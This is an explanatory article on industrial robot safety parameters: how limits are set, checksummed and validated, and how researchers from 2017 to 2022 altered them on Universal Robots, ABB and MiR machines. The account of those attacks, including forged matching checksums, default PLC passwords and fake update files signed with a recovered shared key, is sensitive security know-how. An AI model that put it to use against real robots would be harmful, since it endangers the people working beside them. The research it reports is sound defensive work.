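# Remote changes to robot safety settings and the protections against them

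## What a robot's safety parameters are and who changes them

An industrial robot arm is a jointed, motor-driven machine controlled by a computer. Many arms have built-in limits on how fast they may move, how hard they may press and where they may reach. These limits apply no matter what a program or an AI model commands. Each limit is stored as a value called a *safety parameter*, and a robot's active safety parameters make up its *safety configuration*. A certified part of the control system, the *safety controller*, monitors the robot's motion and stops the robot when it breaks a limit.

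Many changes to a robot's stored safety limits are routine. For example, an arm that moves from packing boxes to polishing metal needs new limits. But a careless technician or an intruder could also widen a limit, possibly over a network, and a company that sends software to many robots over one connection (a *fleet channel*) might be able to widen it on all of them. How serious that would be depends on what the safety controller checks and who has good reason to change the limits.

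### The path of a motion command

For example, a robot arm at a workbench might pick up machined parts and hold them out to a person who inspects them. A program, or an AI model using camera images, decides where the arm should go next. That decision goes to the *main computer*, an ordinary computer that runs the programs and handles the network connection. The main computer then works out a position for every motor.

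*Functional safety and SafeMove* (2025), the robot maker ABB's manual for its own safety controller, describes how the controller checks the robot's motion. The main computer sends the commanded motor positions simultaneously to the safety controller and to the drive system, which powers the motors. The drive system measures the motors' actual positions and sends them to the safety controller through the main computer, but as a separate process. The safety controller compares the commanded and measured positions, and a gap beyond the permitted lag shows that the drives are not moving the motors as commanded. It also compares the robot's position and speed with the stored limits. If a value falls outside those limits, the safety controller stops the robot or switches a signal that indicates a hazard. Two processors run these calculations in parallel.

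The safety controller therefore checks a motion after it has been chosen. It receives motor positions but no camera images, instructions or reasons, so it applies the same limit whether an AI model commands a wild swing or a programmer types one zero too many. This arrangement is attractive because nobody has to show that the model behaves well, as long as the stored numbers are right.

Robots differ in how physically separate the safety controller is from the other control hardware. Universal Robots' *e-Series Service Handbook* (2026) covers a safety control board with its own indicator lights and fuse, and the company's older *Service Manual UR3* (2021) gives separate instructions for replacing that board and the motherboard. ABB builds its safety controller into the robot controller, and on newer hardware the certified safety functions are in the same unit as the main computer.

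### What the parameters limit

Universal Robots, a Danish maker of robot arms that often work near people, lists ten configurable limits in *Safety Related Functions and Interfaces*. They cover the position and speed of each joint, the speed of the arm, its force, momentum and power, the angle of the tool, the time and distance the arm needs to stop, and safety planes, which act as virtual walls.

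The speed limit is the simplest. The safety controller monitors the speed of the elbow and the tool, which also covers everything between them, because no point on that stretch can move faster than both ends. The force limit is for clamping, where the arm pins somebody against a surface. According to Universal Robots' *Safety Functions Table*, the robot continuously calculates how much torque each joint may apply without exceeding the set force. Momentum matters more when the arm hits somebody in passing without pinning them. Limits are less exact than the numbers on the screen. For one of the company's small arms, the same table gives tolerances that include 50 millimetres per second on tool speed and 25 newtons on force.

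The stopping time limit indirectly restricts the robot's speed. Universal Robots' *Robot Limits* explains that if an integrator (the firm that installs the robot for a particular job) sets the limit to 300 milliseconds, the robot caps its speed so that it can always stop within that time. Somebody who raises the limit may therefore make the arm faster without changing any speed setting.

Robot makers enforce virtual walls differently, which affects the safety of anyone standing behind one. A Universal Robots arm slows down before it reaches the wall. An ABB robot starts braking only after its arm has crossed a zone's boundary, so the integrator has to leave room for the overshoot. ABB allows up to 16 zones per robot, each with 4 to 24 corner points, and an integrator can nest them, with a large slow zone around smaller fast ones.

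The fields of a safety laser scanner are also safety parameters. The scanner sweeps the area around the robot and sends a signal when a person steps into a field that the integrator has drawn. ABB offers speed control for robots with such a scanner. On a Universal Robots arm, an external signal can trigger a second, reduced set of limits within 500 milliseconds. A person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the field has to start well outside the arm's reach. Shrinking the field has much the same effect as raising a speed limit.

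One product can accept a very wide spread of values. These are the settings in Hyundai Robotics' *Robot limiting parameters*:

| Parameter | Permitted range | Default |
|---|---|---|
| Tool speed | 1–5,000 mm/s | 1,500 mm/s |
| Tool force | 50–1,000 N | 150 N |
| Mechanical power | 80–1,000 W | 350 W |
| Momentum, without the load | 50–1,000 kg·m/s | 50 kg·m/s |
| Collision-detection sensitivity | 0–200% | 100% |

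The force limit can be set to nearly seven times its default and the momentum limit to twenty times. These are all valid settings, but whether they are safe depends on the site.

Users cannot override a few limits. Universal Robots sets a torque limit for each joint at the factory and gives users no access to it, and ABB's configuration software accepts no speed above 250 millimetres per second for manual mode, in which a person moves the arm with hand controls. The manufacturer may still be able to change such a value in an update. A *fixed ceiling* in the full sense would be set by hardware or unchangeable code, so that the manufacturer could not change it either.

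### Why identical arms need different limits

In *Risk Assessment*, Universal Robots calls a robot arm partly completed machinery, whose safety depends on the tool, the obstacles around it and the other machines. The integrator has to carry out a risk assessment, a structured study of who could get hurt, how and how badly. The safety parameters are based on this study.

The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, the international standard for industrial robots, does not use the term "collaborative robot", on the ground that only an application can be collaborative. In *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026) compared this edition with its 2011 predecessor and concluded from the change that the robot alone does not determine safety.

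Whether a robot arm's safety limits are right depends on what it carries and what surrounds it. If the arm is handing over a rounded plastic housing, a bump on someone's forearm is unpleasant but brief. The same limits are wrong if the arm carries sheet steel with a raw edge at the same speed, or if someone pushes a heavy table against the cell so that a hand can get trapped. ABB calls contact transient when the body part can move away and quasi-static when it cannot.

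Force limits also depend on which part of the body the robot could hit. DGUV, the umbrella association of Germany's statutory accident insurers, describes load limits for each body region. A force that is tolerable at the hip may be too high for the head of a person who bends down into the arm's path, and DGUV says that keeping a robot away from the head and neck normally requires a safely monitored work area.

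ABB's software can calculate a maximum tool force and speed for human contact, which the company describes as conservative. An integrator who pads the arm may raise these limits if the risk assessment supports it and a test confirms it. Two arms of the same model doing the same job may still have different configurations, because on most ABB arms that supervise tool force, a technician must first run a calibration routine on each robot, and the measured values go into that robot's safety configuration.

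Universal Robots warns that hazards can remain insufficiently reduced if the safety parameters differ from those the risk assessment calls for. The safety controller has no copy of that assessment, so it can enforce a limit of 500 newtons but cannot determine whether that limit is right for a particular bench and person.

### How much one number matters

A moving arm's kinetic energy is half its mass times the square of its speed, E = ½mv². With 10 kilograms of moving mass, the energy is ½ × 10 × 0.25² ≈ 0.31 joules at 0.25 metres per second, the cap on manual mode in ABB's software, and ½ × 10 × 1² = 5 joules at 1 metre per second. Quadrupling the speed multiplies the energy by 16, whatever the mass. At constant deceleration *a*, the braking distance is v²/2a, so it also increases 16-fold, not counting the distance the arm travels before the brakes act.

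This is a simplification, because the effective mass in a collision depends on the arm's pose, and force matters more than energy when a hand is trapped. Still, 1 metre per second is not an extreme setting, since it is below the default in the Hyundai table.

### What the safety ratings cover

Universal Robots builds each safety function to performance level d, the second-strictest of five levels that the standard ISO 13849-1 sets for how often a safety function may fail dangerously. Each function also has a category 3 architecture, which means that no single fault may disable it. Designers normally achieve this with two channels that check each other.

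Universal Robots puts the chance of a dangerous failure in each safety function below 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, or less than one in 5.5 million hours. The 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1 required level d for every industrial robot. Hartmann and colleagues report that the 2025 edition allows the lower level b for a class of arms with at most 10 kilograms of moving mass, 50 newtons of force and 250 millimetres per second of speed.

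These ratings measure how reliably the safety controller enforces a limit, not whether the limit is correct. A level d controller will enforce a speed limit that is four times too high just as reliably as a correct one, and comparing two channels won't reveal the error if both read the same wrong value.

### Who has a hand in the configuration

The manufacturer decides which parameters exist, sets the range and default for each, and writes the software that reads them. ABB also supplies template configurations for particular arms as a starting point.

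The integrator does most of the remaining work. Universal Robots' *Integration and Responsibility* lists the integrator's duties, which include setting the correct safety settings, ensuring that nobody modifies the safety measures, and *validation*, which means testing the safety functions on the installed robot and recording that the configuration is fit for use. The site owner may act as its own integrator. Otherwise, it takes over a working installation and the responsibility for running it. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 standard now separates this "user", the entity responsible for operation, from the "operator", the person who performs tasks with the robot. The operator is exposed to the risk and normally should not change the limits. ABB advises sites to withhold the necessary permissions from ordinary operators, and manufacturers back such rules with passwords and checksums.

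ABB expects people to configure the safety controller once and then leave it alone until the robot gets a new job. In practice maintenance staff will revisit the configuration more often, because ABB asks for a review whenever somebody replaces the tool or any part of the robot, rebuilds the cell, shifts a coordinate system or changes the system parameters, which are ordinary settings outside the safety configuration. Legitimate changes to the limits are therefore to be expected, and a protection that forbade all changes would be unusable.

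A newer role is the fleet operator, a company that runs robots at many sites from one place. ISO names manufacturers, integrators, employers, employees and maintenance providers among the stakeholders in its standard, but does not list fleet operators separately. They would presumably count as users or service providers. Factories with many robots already have a reason to standardize. ABB lets them build a protected basic configuration as a template for every robot, and someone then adds the parts specific to each one.

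### Three ways to defeat a limit

A robot can hurt someone while staying within its safety limits. An arm moving at a permitted speed can still press a blade into a hand or drop a heavy part on someone's foot, and Universal Robots states that its safety system does not monitor the gripper. Preventing harm from such commands requires better programs and AI models, and a risk assessment that foresees them.

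Someone could instead break the safety controller or switch it off. Category 3 design addresses accidental faults. If a wire in the emergency-stop circuit is cut, for example, a Universal Robots arm detects the fault and stops. Manufacturers also restrict the modes that turn off monitoring. ABB's service mode turns off position and speed monitoring only in manual operation, and the safety controller restores the monitoring when someone selects automatic mode.

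The remaining way is to change the stored value, which is the subject from here on. Every component still works after the change. The safety controller passes its self-tests, the two channels agree, and the robot stops exactly as configured, but too late. The problem is visible only if someone compares the value in use with the one the integrator validated.

All of this assumes that the robot has a safety controller. ISO's standard applies to industrial robots in workplaces closed to the public. It excludes consumer products, service robots in places open to the public, and the hazards of mobility when an arm is mounted on a moving platform. The standard therefore does not cover home robots and only partly covers walking humanoids, so many of these machines may have no separate safety controller. The speed limit on such a robot could be a variable in the software that runs the AI model, in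 which case anyone who can replace that software can also change the limit.

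## Before 2017: passwords, keys, checksums and sign-off

Older industrial robots had few stored safety limits. A mechanical stop, a block of metal bolted to the arm, kept a joint from turning too far. If other equipment depended on the arm's position, a cam on the joint pressed a switch at a certain angle. According to ABB's *New generation robot safety*, these position switches sent signals to relays or a safety PLC, a programmable controller built for safety functions. The PLC typically also received a signal about people nearby, for example from a light curtain.

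ABB began to replace this hardware with electronics and stored values in 2007. Safety Solutions' *Robotic safety concept* (2007), a notice from ABB's Australian company, offers electronic position switches as a remedy for cams that get dirty, wear out and need constant adjustment. According to ABB (2016), its safety controller, SafeMove, followed in 2008. At the launch, ABB told customers they would need fewer light curtains, safety relays, mechanical stops and barriers.

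Standards changed in the same period. ISO (2006) issued an edition of ISO 10218-1 that it has since withdrawn, and ABB named changes in ISO 10218 as part of the basis for SafeMove. *News About Changes in Robot Standards*, from the American automation trade association A3, lists safety-rated axis limiting among the new features. A controller that meets certain criteria may limit a joint in software, and that limit counts as a safety measure. A3 also describes this limiting as the technology that makes collaborative operation possible.

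Software safety settings can do much more than a metal stop, which can restrict the range of one joint but cannot limit speed or force, or form a virtual wall around a workbench. However, a technician has to go to the robot with tools to move a metal stop, and anyone who walks past can see the change. The stop also sets a fixed limit on the joint's range, but ABB now offers monitored joint ranges as an alternative, so some robots use a stored number in place of the metal stop.

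### One change from start to finish

Suppose a new risk assessment supports raising an arm's tool-speed limit from 0.4 to 0.6 metres per second. The integrator first has to unlock the settings. Universal Robots' *UR3e User Manual* (2026) describes an arm whose limits anyone can view on the teach pendant, a handheld touchscreen. Changing them requires a safety password, which someone must set first. Universal Robots' *PolyScope Manual* (2019), which covers an older generation of arms, describes nearly the same procedure. In both cases, the arm loses power while the settings are unlocked, so it cannot move under partly edited limits. Leaving the safety screen locks the settings again.

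Hyundai Robotics' *Password setting* requires the password at the end, when a designated administrator has to enter it to save the changes. ABB uses accounts with separate permissions. Anyone may draft or view a configuration, but loading it onto the robot requires a permission called Safety Services. With separate accounts, a site can withdraw one technician's rights without giving everybody else a new password.

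The software rejects some mistakes as the integrator types. In the older Universal Robots software, an invalid entry turns its field red, and the force limit accepts only values from 100 to 250 newtons. Typing 1,500 instead of 150 therefore fails, but typing 250 does not. ABB's configuration software runs on a PC and can draw a zone automatically around the path of a simulated program. This saves time, but the zone is fitted to the program, so the integrator still has to check that it suits the people nearby. Editing the saved file with any other software makes it invalid, and the robot will not run with it.

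The new speed limit has no effect yet. When the integrator applies the change on a Universal Robots arm, a window lists the safety configuration in SI units, whatever units the integrator normally uses. The arm stays without power until the integrator confirms the values or goes back to the old ones. If the pendant is the only place to confirm, this is a *local confirmation*, a step that a person at the robot must take before a new safety configuration takes effect.

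On ABB robots, by contrast, a technician can load the configuration file and restart the controller from a connected computer, and the new configuration is active after the restart. The approval steps on the pendant come later. They record that somebody checked the configuration, but they don't stop it from taking effect before the check.

Integrators next check that the robot has the intended configuration by comparing checksums. A *checksum* is a short number calculated from data, without using a secret, so that people can notice when the data has changed. ABB's software puts one in a configuration report, which the company recommends printing, and the pendant shows the checksum of the configuration on the robot. If the two numbers differ, the report does not describe the configuration on the robot. ABB lists this comparison after the physical tests, but a technician who makes it first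 avoids testing the wrong file.

ABB requires physical tests of whatever has changed, because a matching checksum does not show that the robot will stop at 0.6 metres per second. To test a speed limit, the technician writes a short program that moves the tool slightly faster than the limit and checks that the robot stops. The technician tests the elbow separately, with the arm folded so that the elbow points outward while the tool stays close to the axis of the base. To test a zone, the technician moves the tool across the boundary at two or more points on each side, including the top and bottom. ABB suggests approaching at the highest permitted speed, to see whether the margin covers the braking distance. A force test requires a measuring device for the tool to press against.

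These tests can catch errors that comparing numbers will miss, such as a zone on the wrong side of a table. They also take time, because the technician has to repeat the joint-range test at both ends of the range for every joint. ABB recommends writing programs for the tests so that people can rerun them after the next change.

The technician then signs the report for each function. The report lists every safety parameter and includes a floor plan of the robot and its zones. The technician then marks the configuration as Validated on the pendant. The person responsible for safety approves the work and marks it as Locked, which requires a separate permission. Two people have therefore looked at the change, unless the site gives both permissions to one person. The robot can still run in automatic mode with an unlocked configuration, which only produces a warning message.

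### Partial changes, backups and updates

To avoid the slow work of retesting everything after each small change, ABB lets an integrator divide the configuration into up to ten protected groups, each with its own checksum. One group might hold the zones and another the connections to other safety equipment. After a change, only the groups whose checksums have changed need retesting, although ABB recommends looking over the whole configuration.

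The safety PLC can read these checksums from the robot and compare them with values the integrator has stored in the PLC. This is more dependable than asking a person to remember a number. A user can still take an element out of a protected group and edit it, but this changes the group's checksum, and the controller logs an event.

ABB requires no new validation tests or report after a backup is restored, because the restored configuration is identical to the saved one. That makes sense when a technician replaces a broken controller. It is riskier when somebody restores a backup made before the cell was rebuilt, because the old limits are treated as already validated even though they were validated for the previous layout.

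The same stored settings can have a different effect after a software update. An ordinary ABB system upgrade keeps the safety configuration, its checksum and its lock. But if the upgrade includes a new version of the safety controller's software, ABB requires the site to update and validate the configuration again.

Older Universal Robots arms normally stay below the safety limit by a built-in margin. With a speed limit of 250 millimetres per second and a margin of 150, the arm moves at no more than 100. The company warns that a software update may change such margins. The arm could then move faster in everyday work, still under its limit, without any change to a safety parameter. The company therefore tells integrators to base the risk assessment on the limit and ignore the margin.

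### How people read a checksum

A checksum is useful only if there is a trustworthy number to compare it with. ABB relies on the signed report for that number. Universal Robots displays the checksum in the top right corner of the pendant and calculates it only from the safety settings, so ordinary programming doesn't change it. The company asks integrators to tell operators in the site's manual to check the safety configuration before they work near the robot, for instance by looking at the checksum. This is quick, but the operator has to know the right value. *Safety Checksum*, a post in the company's user forum, explains that other equipment can read the number too.

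MiR, which makes mobile robots that carry loads around factories and warehouses, publishes the correct checksums in its *Safety configuration file*. The file lists five for each of two models: one for the safety PLC and two for each of the robot's laser scanners. A mismatch therefore also shows which component has changed. Reading the current checksums takes more work than on a Universal Robots arm, because the technician has to connect to the robot's network and open the scanner manufacturer's software. The published checksums apply only to the original configuration, so if an integrator has a good reason to redraw a scanner field, the site needs its own record of the new checksum.

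### A checksum by hand

The cyclic redundancy check, or CRC, is a common kind of checksum. It treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. The division is easier than ordinary long division because there is no carrying or borrowing. Subtracting one digit from another gives 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

For example, the new speed limit of 0.6 metres per second is 6 when counted in tenths, which is 0110 in binary. The divisor here is 1011. A four-digit divisor leaves a three-digit remainder, so the calculation starts with three zeros added to the end of the value. The divisor then goes under the first 1, and the step repeats until only the last three digits can contain a 1.

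```
0110000    the value 0110 and three zeros
 1011
-------
0011100
  1011
-------
0001010
   1011
-------
0000001    the remainder is 001
```

The checksum is 001. The old limit of 0.4, or 0100, has the checksum 111, so the integrator's change is visible. Suppose a memory fault then flips the first digit of the new value, changing 0110 to 1110 and raising the limit from 0.6 to 1.4 metres per second. The same division gives 100, which does not match the stored 001, and the controller can refuse to run.

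A CRC like this one detects every error in a single digit. But there are sixteen possible values and only eight three-digit checksums, so each checksum belongs to two values. The value 1101, or 1.3 metres per second, also gives 001, so a fault that turned 0110 into 1101 would go unnoticed.

Longer checksums make such coincidences rare. MiR's have eight hexadecimal digits, or 32 bits, which allow 2³² different values. If an error scrambles the data at random, the chance that the result still matches the old checksum is about 1 in 4.3 billion. With four hexadecimal digits, it would be 1 in 65,536. These odds apply only to accidental changes. The formula contains no secret, so anyone who knows it can change the data on purpose and calculate a matching checksum.

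### What the standards require

The 2015 edition of ISO 13849-1, the standard that defines the performance levels, already had a clause on setting these values, under the name software-based parameterization. The clause requires a dedicated tool from the supplier of the safety system, with a password or other protection against unauthorized changes. It also requires measures against entries outside the valid range, data damaged or cut short on its way to the device, and faults in the tool itself. IEC 62061, a related standard for machine control systems, has similar rules.

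ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2023), the current edition of ISO 13849-1, covers the subject at greater length, with separate sections on what can influence safety parameters, verifying the setting tool and documenting the work.

SEW-Eurodrive, a German manufacturer of motors and drives, applies such rules in a product. Its *Test concept and test procedure* assumes that the technician's PC and the setting program may contain faults, since neither is safety-rated. When the technician connects to the safety module, the program therefore prompts for the module's key ID, which guards against setting up the wrong one. It also checks whether the entries are plausible as it sends them, and finally produces an acceptance report for validation.

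Universal Robots deals with the same risk on its pendant, which could in principle display one limit while the robot uses another. The pendant's software continuously compares the displayed safety parameters with those in use. The company's *C203 PolyScope detected a mismatch between the shown and (to be) applied* describes the error that appears when they differ.

In all of these examples the fault is accidental. A related standard for earth-moving machines, iTeh Standards' *EN ISO 19014-4:2020* (2020), covers safe parameter updates, data integrity and verification of the settings, but explicitly leaves cybersecurity to other standards.

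### Keys, jumpers and labels

A technician can write a password on a note, read it out over the phone or type it on a distant computer, so entering it does not show that anyone is standing at the robot. Physical measures link a change to a particular location, some more reliably than others.

The traditional example is a key switch that selects manual or automatic mode. To turn it, someone must be at the cabinet with the key. If the key is always left in the switch, turning it still shows that somebody was there, but not that they had permission. A lockable mode selector works in much the same way. While it is locked, only someone with the key can unlock it and change the mode.

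Some newer controllers have no key. The mode selectors that ABB lists for its current controllers use a PIN instead, which shows only that somebody knows the number. On a Universal Robots arm, a user can change the mode on the pendant or through a software interface, so the selected mode doesn't show where the user is.

The enabling button on many pendants gives better evidence that someone is at the pendant. In manual mode, a Universal Robots arm with such a button runs its program only while somebody holds the button halfway down. The arm stops if they let go or squeeze hard, as a startled person might, so there is normally a hand on the pendant while the arm moves. But the button protects people while they program the robot. It does not protect the safety parameters, which people edit while the arm has no power.

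Some electronic devices have a write-protect jumper, a small removable bridge between two pins on a circuit board. In one position, it blocks changes to the stored settings until somebody opens the housing and moves it, which no network command can do. A changed setting is therefore firm evidence that a person was at the device, but it doesn't show when they were there. If the technician forgets to put the jumper back, anyone who connects later can change the settings.

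SEW-Eurodrive's *Resetting the password* describes how to reset the password for the safety module in one of its drives. A technician switches off the system, removes the electronics cover and reads a master password from a label inside. The first person to read the master password must be at the open machine, but after that, knowing it no longer shows that someone is present. SEW-Eurodrive therefore tells customers to restrict access to the master password as strictly as access to the normal one.

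### What the designers wanted to prevent

These measures should be judged as protection against accidental changes and casual tampering, not against hackers. SEW-Eurodrive's *IT security of the product* states that the fixed access data for one of its products are meant "to protect against unintentional modification" and not to stop attacks. Universal Robots' instruction to keep unauthorized persons away from the safety settings, for example with a password, also covers casual tampering.

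Mistakes and casual tampering are plausible everyday causes of a wrong limit. Somebody mistypes a number, loads the file for the neighbouring robot or leaves a temporary setting in place after a repair. An operator who finds the arm too slow may want to raise its speed. A password and a second look at the values take little effort and work well against these problems, and a 32-bit checksum is more than adequate for detecting damaged data. A technician who knows the password and is under pressure to meet a production target is harder to stop. Requiring a second person's approval helps, as does removing the reason for the change. ISO now has a clause on minimizing people's motivation to defeat safety functions.

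Stricter protection also has drawbacks, so designers who expected honest users had good reason to make password recovery easy. If the only person who knows the password has left the company, a label inside the cover lets a technician get the line running again the same night. Without such a recovery method, the site might have to replace the module, or its staff might write the password on the cabinet door as a precaution.

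Their reasoning depends on who can reach the settings. When a robot worked on its own, or was cabled to a single PC beside it, anyone who wanted to change a limit normally had to walk up to the machine, in view of the people who worked there. Once the robot is on a network, that person may be somewhere else.

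## 2017 to 2022: researchers alter safety settings over networks and through update files

Between 2017 and 2022, four groups of researchers tested whether someone without permission could alter a robot's safety settings or the equipment that supports them. They tested arms from Universal Robots and ABB and a mobile robot from MiR. None of the groups attacked a working factory, and the manufacturers have since changed much of the software involved.

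### A changed limit with an unchanged checksum

IOActive (2017), a security firm in Seattle, examined three arms from Universal Robots: the UR3, UR5 and UR10. Lucas Apa, a consultant at the firm, combined six security flaws to take over the main computer through the network and replace the safety configuration. The new configuration changed the safety limits and disabled the safety planes and the inputs for emergency buttons and sensors. Apa could then move the arm with commands sent over the network.

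The safety password didn't prevent this because it protects the editing screen on the pendant, and Apa changed the stored settings without using that screen. The next safeguard was the checksum. IOActive noted that integrators often write the correct number on the hardware, so Apa gave the altered settings the same checksum as the originals, which required no password or key. An operator comparing the pendant with the note would have seen matching numbers, even though the virtual walls were gone.

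Apa ran the demonstration on Universal Robots' own simulator, using the real control program from the robot's software. The result is good evidence about that program, which contained the flaws and loaded the altered settings, but weaker evidence about a physical arm. A physical arm also has a separate safety control board that monitors its motion. The simulator has no such board, so the demonstration did not test whether the board would have accepted every altered value. IOActive also described a possible attack on all 64 such arms at one Chinese company, but its demonstration involved only one robot.

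IOActive reported the flaws in January 2017, found all of them still present in the version that Universal Robots released in May, and published the technical details in August. Fortune's *Popular Robots Have Security Flaws That Could Make Them Dangerous* (2017) quoted a Universal Robots spokesman, who replied that the company was aware of the report, monitored any potential vulnerability and sold products that "undergo rigorous safety certification". This reply doesn't answer the criticism, because the safety ratings concern accidental failures and Apa's change was deliberate.

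Another manufacturer, Rethink Robotics, seems to have reacted faster. Within about a month, it had apparently fixed the flaws that IOActive found in its robots, although Dark Reading's *How to Hack a Robot* reports that the researchers did not test the new version.

### A false display on an ABB pendant

Also in 2017, Quarta, Pogliani and colleagues studied a more traditional machine in *An Experimental Security Analysis of an Industrial Robot Controller*. It was a caged ABB IRB140 arm with a widely used controller, the IRC5, and the installation cost about $75,000. The researchers took full control of the main computer over a network without knowing a valid password, then tried to cause several kinds of damage.

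The researchers first halved one value in the software that steers the arm's first joint. The tool strayed from its path by less than 2 millimetres, which could ruin a workpiece but would pose little danger to a bystander. They then altered the pendant's software so that the screen showed manual mode with the motors off while the arm was in automatic mode with the motors on. Anyone who trusted the screen might have walked up to an arm that could start moving. The researchers also prepared false calibration data but didn't run the arm with it because they expected it to wreck the machine, and a technician who normally operated the robot agreed.

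Three protections failed in these tests. The researchers could bypass the controller's password-protected user accounts. The controller scrambled its sensitive configuration files, but anyone who studied the software could learn to unscramble them. The pendant accepted new software without checking who had made it. ABB told the researchers that the weak protection of the stored passwords was "by design", because the accounts were meant more to prevent users' mistakes than to stop attackers. The designers of the older passwords and checksums had reasoned the same way.

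Quarta and colleagues describe tampering with safety limits, such as the maximum speed in manual mode, as a possible attack, but they did not carry it out. They also left out optional equipment, so they did not test a configurable safety controller such as ABB's SafeMove. Their arm had a simpler safety board that users cannot program, built mostly from fixed circuits and relays. The emergency stop and the key switch for the operating mode were wired to this board. A person who noticed something wrong could therefore still stop the arm, but the false display made it less likely that anyone would notice in time.

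The researchers were more worried about ABB's YuMi, a robot that works beside people without a cage. Its users change the operating mode on the pendant's screen instead of turning a key. The researchers had no YuMi to test, but its software was nearly the same as that of the robot they had tested, and they found signs that an intruder who controlled the pendant could also change the mode.

ABB confirmed all the flaws, patched or mitigated them, and issued an advisory before the study appeared so that customers had time to update. However, Quarta and colleagues point out that factories often delay updates because they can halt production or introduce new faults.

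### How many robots were within reach

To find robots that an intruder could reach over the internet, Quarta and colleagues spent about two weeks searching for the names of large robot manufacturers on two services that index internet-connected devices. They found 28 entries, which they count as 28 exposed robots. The true number may be slightly lower, since the list has five ABB entries and the text mentions three distinct ABB controllers. One of those three had its access control switched off. The researchers did not connect to any of the robots.

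The 28 robots were a tiny fraction of the roughly 1.3 million industrial robots that the industry expected to be in use by 2018, but the search covered only one type of network service and would have missed most robots on factory networks. The researchers also found 1,044 industrial routers of a make that robot manufacturers resell for remote maintenance. Nobody knows how many of these routers were connected to robots. The researchers discovered a flaw in one such router that exposed its configuration, and the manufacturer then fixed the flaw.

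The same team sent a survey to 50 robotics experts and received 20 responses, 11 from people with only academic experience. Some respondents skipped questions.

| Question | Yes | No |
|---|---|---|
| Can people reach the robot controllers from the internet? | 5 | 13 |
| Does the site enforce access rules on the robot? | 13 | 5 |
| Has anyone audited the network that controls the robots? | 2 | 15 |
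| Are employees accountable for changes to robot programs? | 9 | 9 |
| Has the site customized the safety measures? | 11 | 7 |
| Is a cyberattack on robots a realistic threat? | 8 | 9 |

The survey is too small for statistically significant results, as its authors acknowledge, and practices in a university laboratory are a poor guide to those in a car plant. Still, only 2 of 17 respondents reported an audit of the robot network, so at most of these sites nobody had checked whether an outsider could get into it.

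### A replaced safety program on a mobile robot

The MiR100, one of MiR's mobile robots, has laser scanners that detect people and a safety PLC that cuts power to the motors when something is too close. In *Case study*, Taurer, Breiling and colleagues (2019) went further than changing a setting and replaced the program on this PLC with a version that ignored the scanners.

*An Introduction to Robot System Cybersecurity* (Zhu, Rass and colleagues, 2021) reports that after the change, the robot still detected obstacles but no longer stopped for them, and that the same kind of change could disable the emergency stop. Bernhard Dieber, who co-wrote the book, had also worked on the original study.

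The safety PLC required a password before it accepted a new program, but it still had its default password. The robot's own wireless network was not separated from the network that connected its internal parts, so the researchers could reach the safety PLC without first taking over the main computer. The checksums that MiR publishes for its safety PLC might have revealed that the program had been replaced, but only to a technician who connected to the robot and compared them.

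Alias Robotics, a company that sells security software for robots, later demonstrated the danger in *Penetration Testing MiR*. With its safety functions disabled, a robot weighing more than 70 kilograms drove into an object at 1.5 metres per second. A 70-kilogram robot at that speed has about 79 joules of kinetic energy (½ × 70 × 1.5²), about 16 times as much as an arm with 10 kilograms of moving mass at 1 metre per second. The robot still navigated normally, so people nearby might have noticed nothing until it failed to stop.

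MiR acknowledged the problem in 2019. According to MiR's *PSA-007* (2021), every robot shipped from June 2020 onwards has a unique password for its safety PLC, printed on a sheet that comes with the robot. Older robots still have the flaw unless their owners have changed the password themselves. CISA's *Mobile Industrial Robots Vehicles and MiR Fleet Software*, an advisory from the US government's cybersecurity agency, lists five affected models.

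MiR also made its internal network harder to reach. MiR's *PSA-004* describes a firewall in one later software version and a login requirement for one of the control interfaces in another. Alias Robotics complained that it had contacted MiR for months without result before these changes. Alias Robotics had a product to sell to worried owners, so its account is not neutral, but MiR did not publish its advisory on the password until May 2021.

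### A false update for a UR3

The last of the four studies, *Security Analysis of Software Updates for Industrial Robots* (Chan, Chow and Tang, 2022), examined the files that Universal Robots distributes to update the UR3 and did not involve a network attack. The researchers developed their tests on the company's simulator and then confirmed the results on a real arm.

Each update file had two apparent protections, encryption and a checksum. Encryption hides a file's contents, but it shows who made the file only if outsiders don't have the key. Every version the researchers examined used the same key, which they recovered. They could then produce a false update, encrypt it with that key and calculate a matching checksum. The robot never checked that the file came from Universal Robots, so it could not distinguish the false update from an official one.

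Chan and colleagues used a false update to remove the arm's passwords, including the safety password. The update did not itself widen any safety limit, but the arm then allowed changes to any safety setting. A more cautious design would have refused all such changes until somebody restored the password.

A false update could also be hard to undo. The UR3 does not install older software, so a false file that it accepts as a newer version can prevent the owner from reinstalling the last official one. The researchers expected a carefully made file to leave few or no traces in the robot's records.

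Someone had to load these files at the robot from a USB stick, so the study is direct evidence of what a dishonest technician, or an honest one with a bad file, could do. It is only indirect evidence about updates sent to a fleet over a network. If a robot accepts any well-formed update from a USB stick, a network connection that delivered the same files would need some other check on where they came from. Blocking the USB and network ports did not fully solve the problem, because the researchers found that a person at the touchscreen could still get the same result.

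The chapter reports no reply from Universal Robots. It recommends digital signatures, which only the holder of a private key can produce. Quarta and colleagues had earlier recommended them for ABB's software and configuration files.

### Why the checks failed together

On the Universal Robots arms, one computer stored the safety settings and the password, and its software displayed the checksum. A single break-in to the main computer of a robot built this way may therefore give an attacker control of the safety limits, the password that protects them and the checksum that people use to check them.

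Some other checks from before 2017 have the same weakness. An intruder who controls the pendant software of a Universal Robots arm could presumably also falsify the comparison between the displayed limits and those in use. A separate safety PLC that reads the robot's checksum is only as reliable as the computer that supplies that checksum.

Altered safety settings are much harder to hide from a physical test. If a technician reran the speed test on an arm whose limit had been secretly raised, the arm would exceed the old limit without stopping, whatever the pendant displayed. But technicians normally run these tests after a change they know about.

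Separate safety hardware made a difference in the ABB study, where the researchers controlled the main computer but did not alter the safety board, which users cannot program. The MiR100 also had a dedicated safety PLC, but this did not protect the robot because the PLC accepted a new program from anyone on the internal network who had the password. Who can change a safety controller therefore matters more than whether it is a separate device. *Security of controlled manufacturing systems in the connected factory* (2019), a follow-up by the Quarta group, cites an earlier case from outside robotics, the 2017 malware TRITON, which targeted a plant's safety system.

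### What Universal Robots changed afterwards

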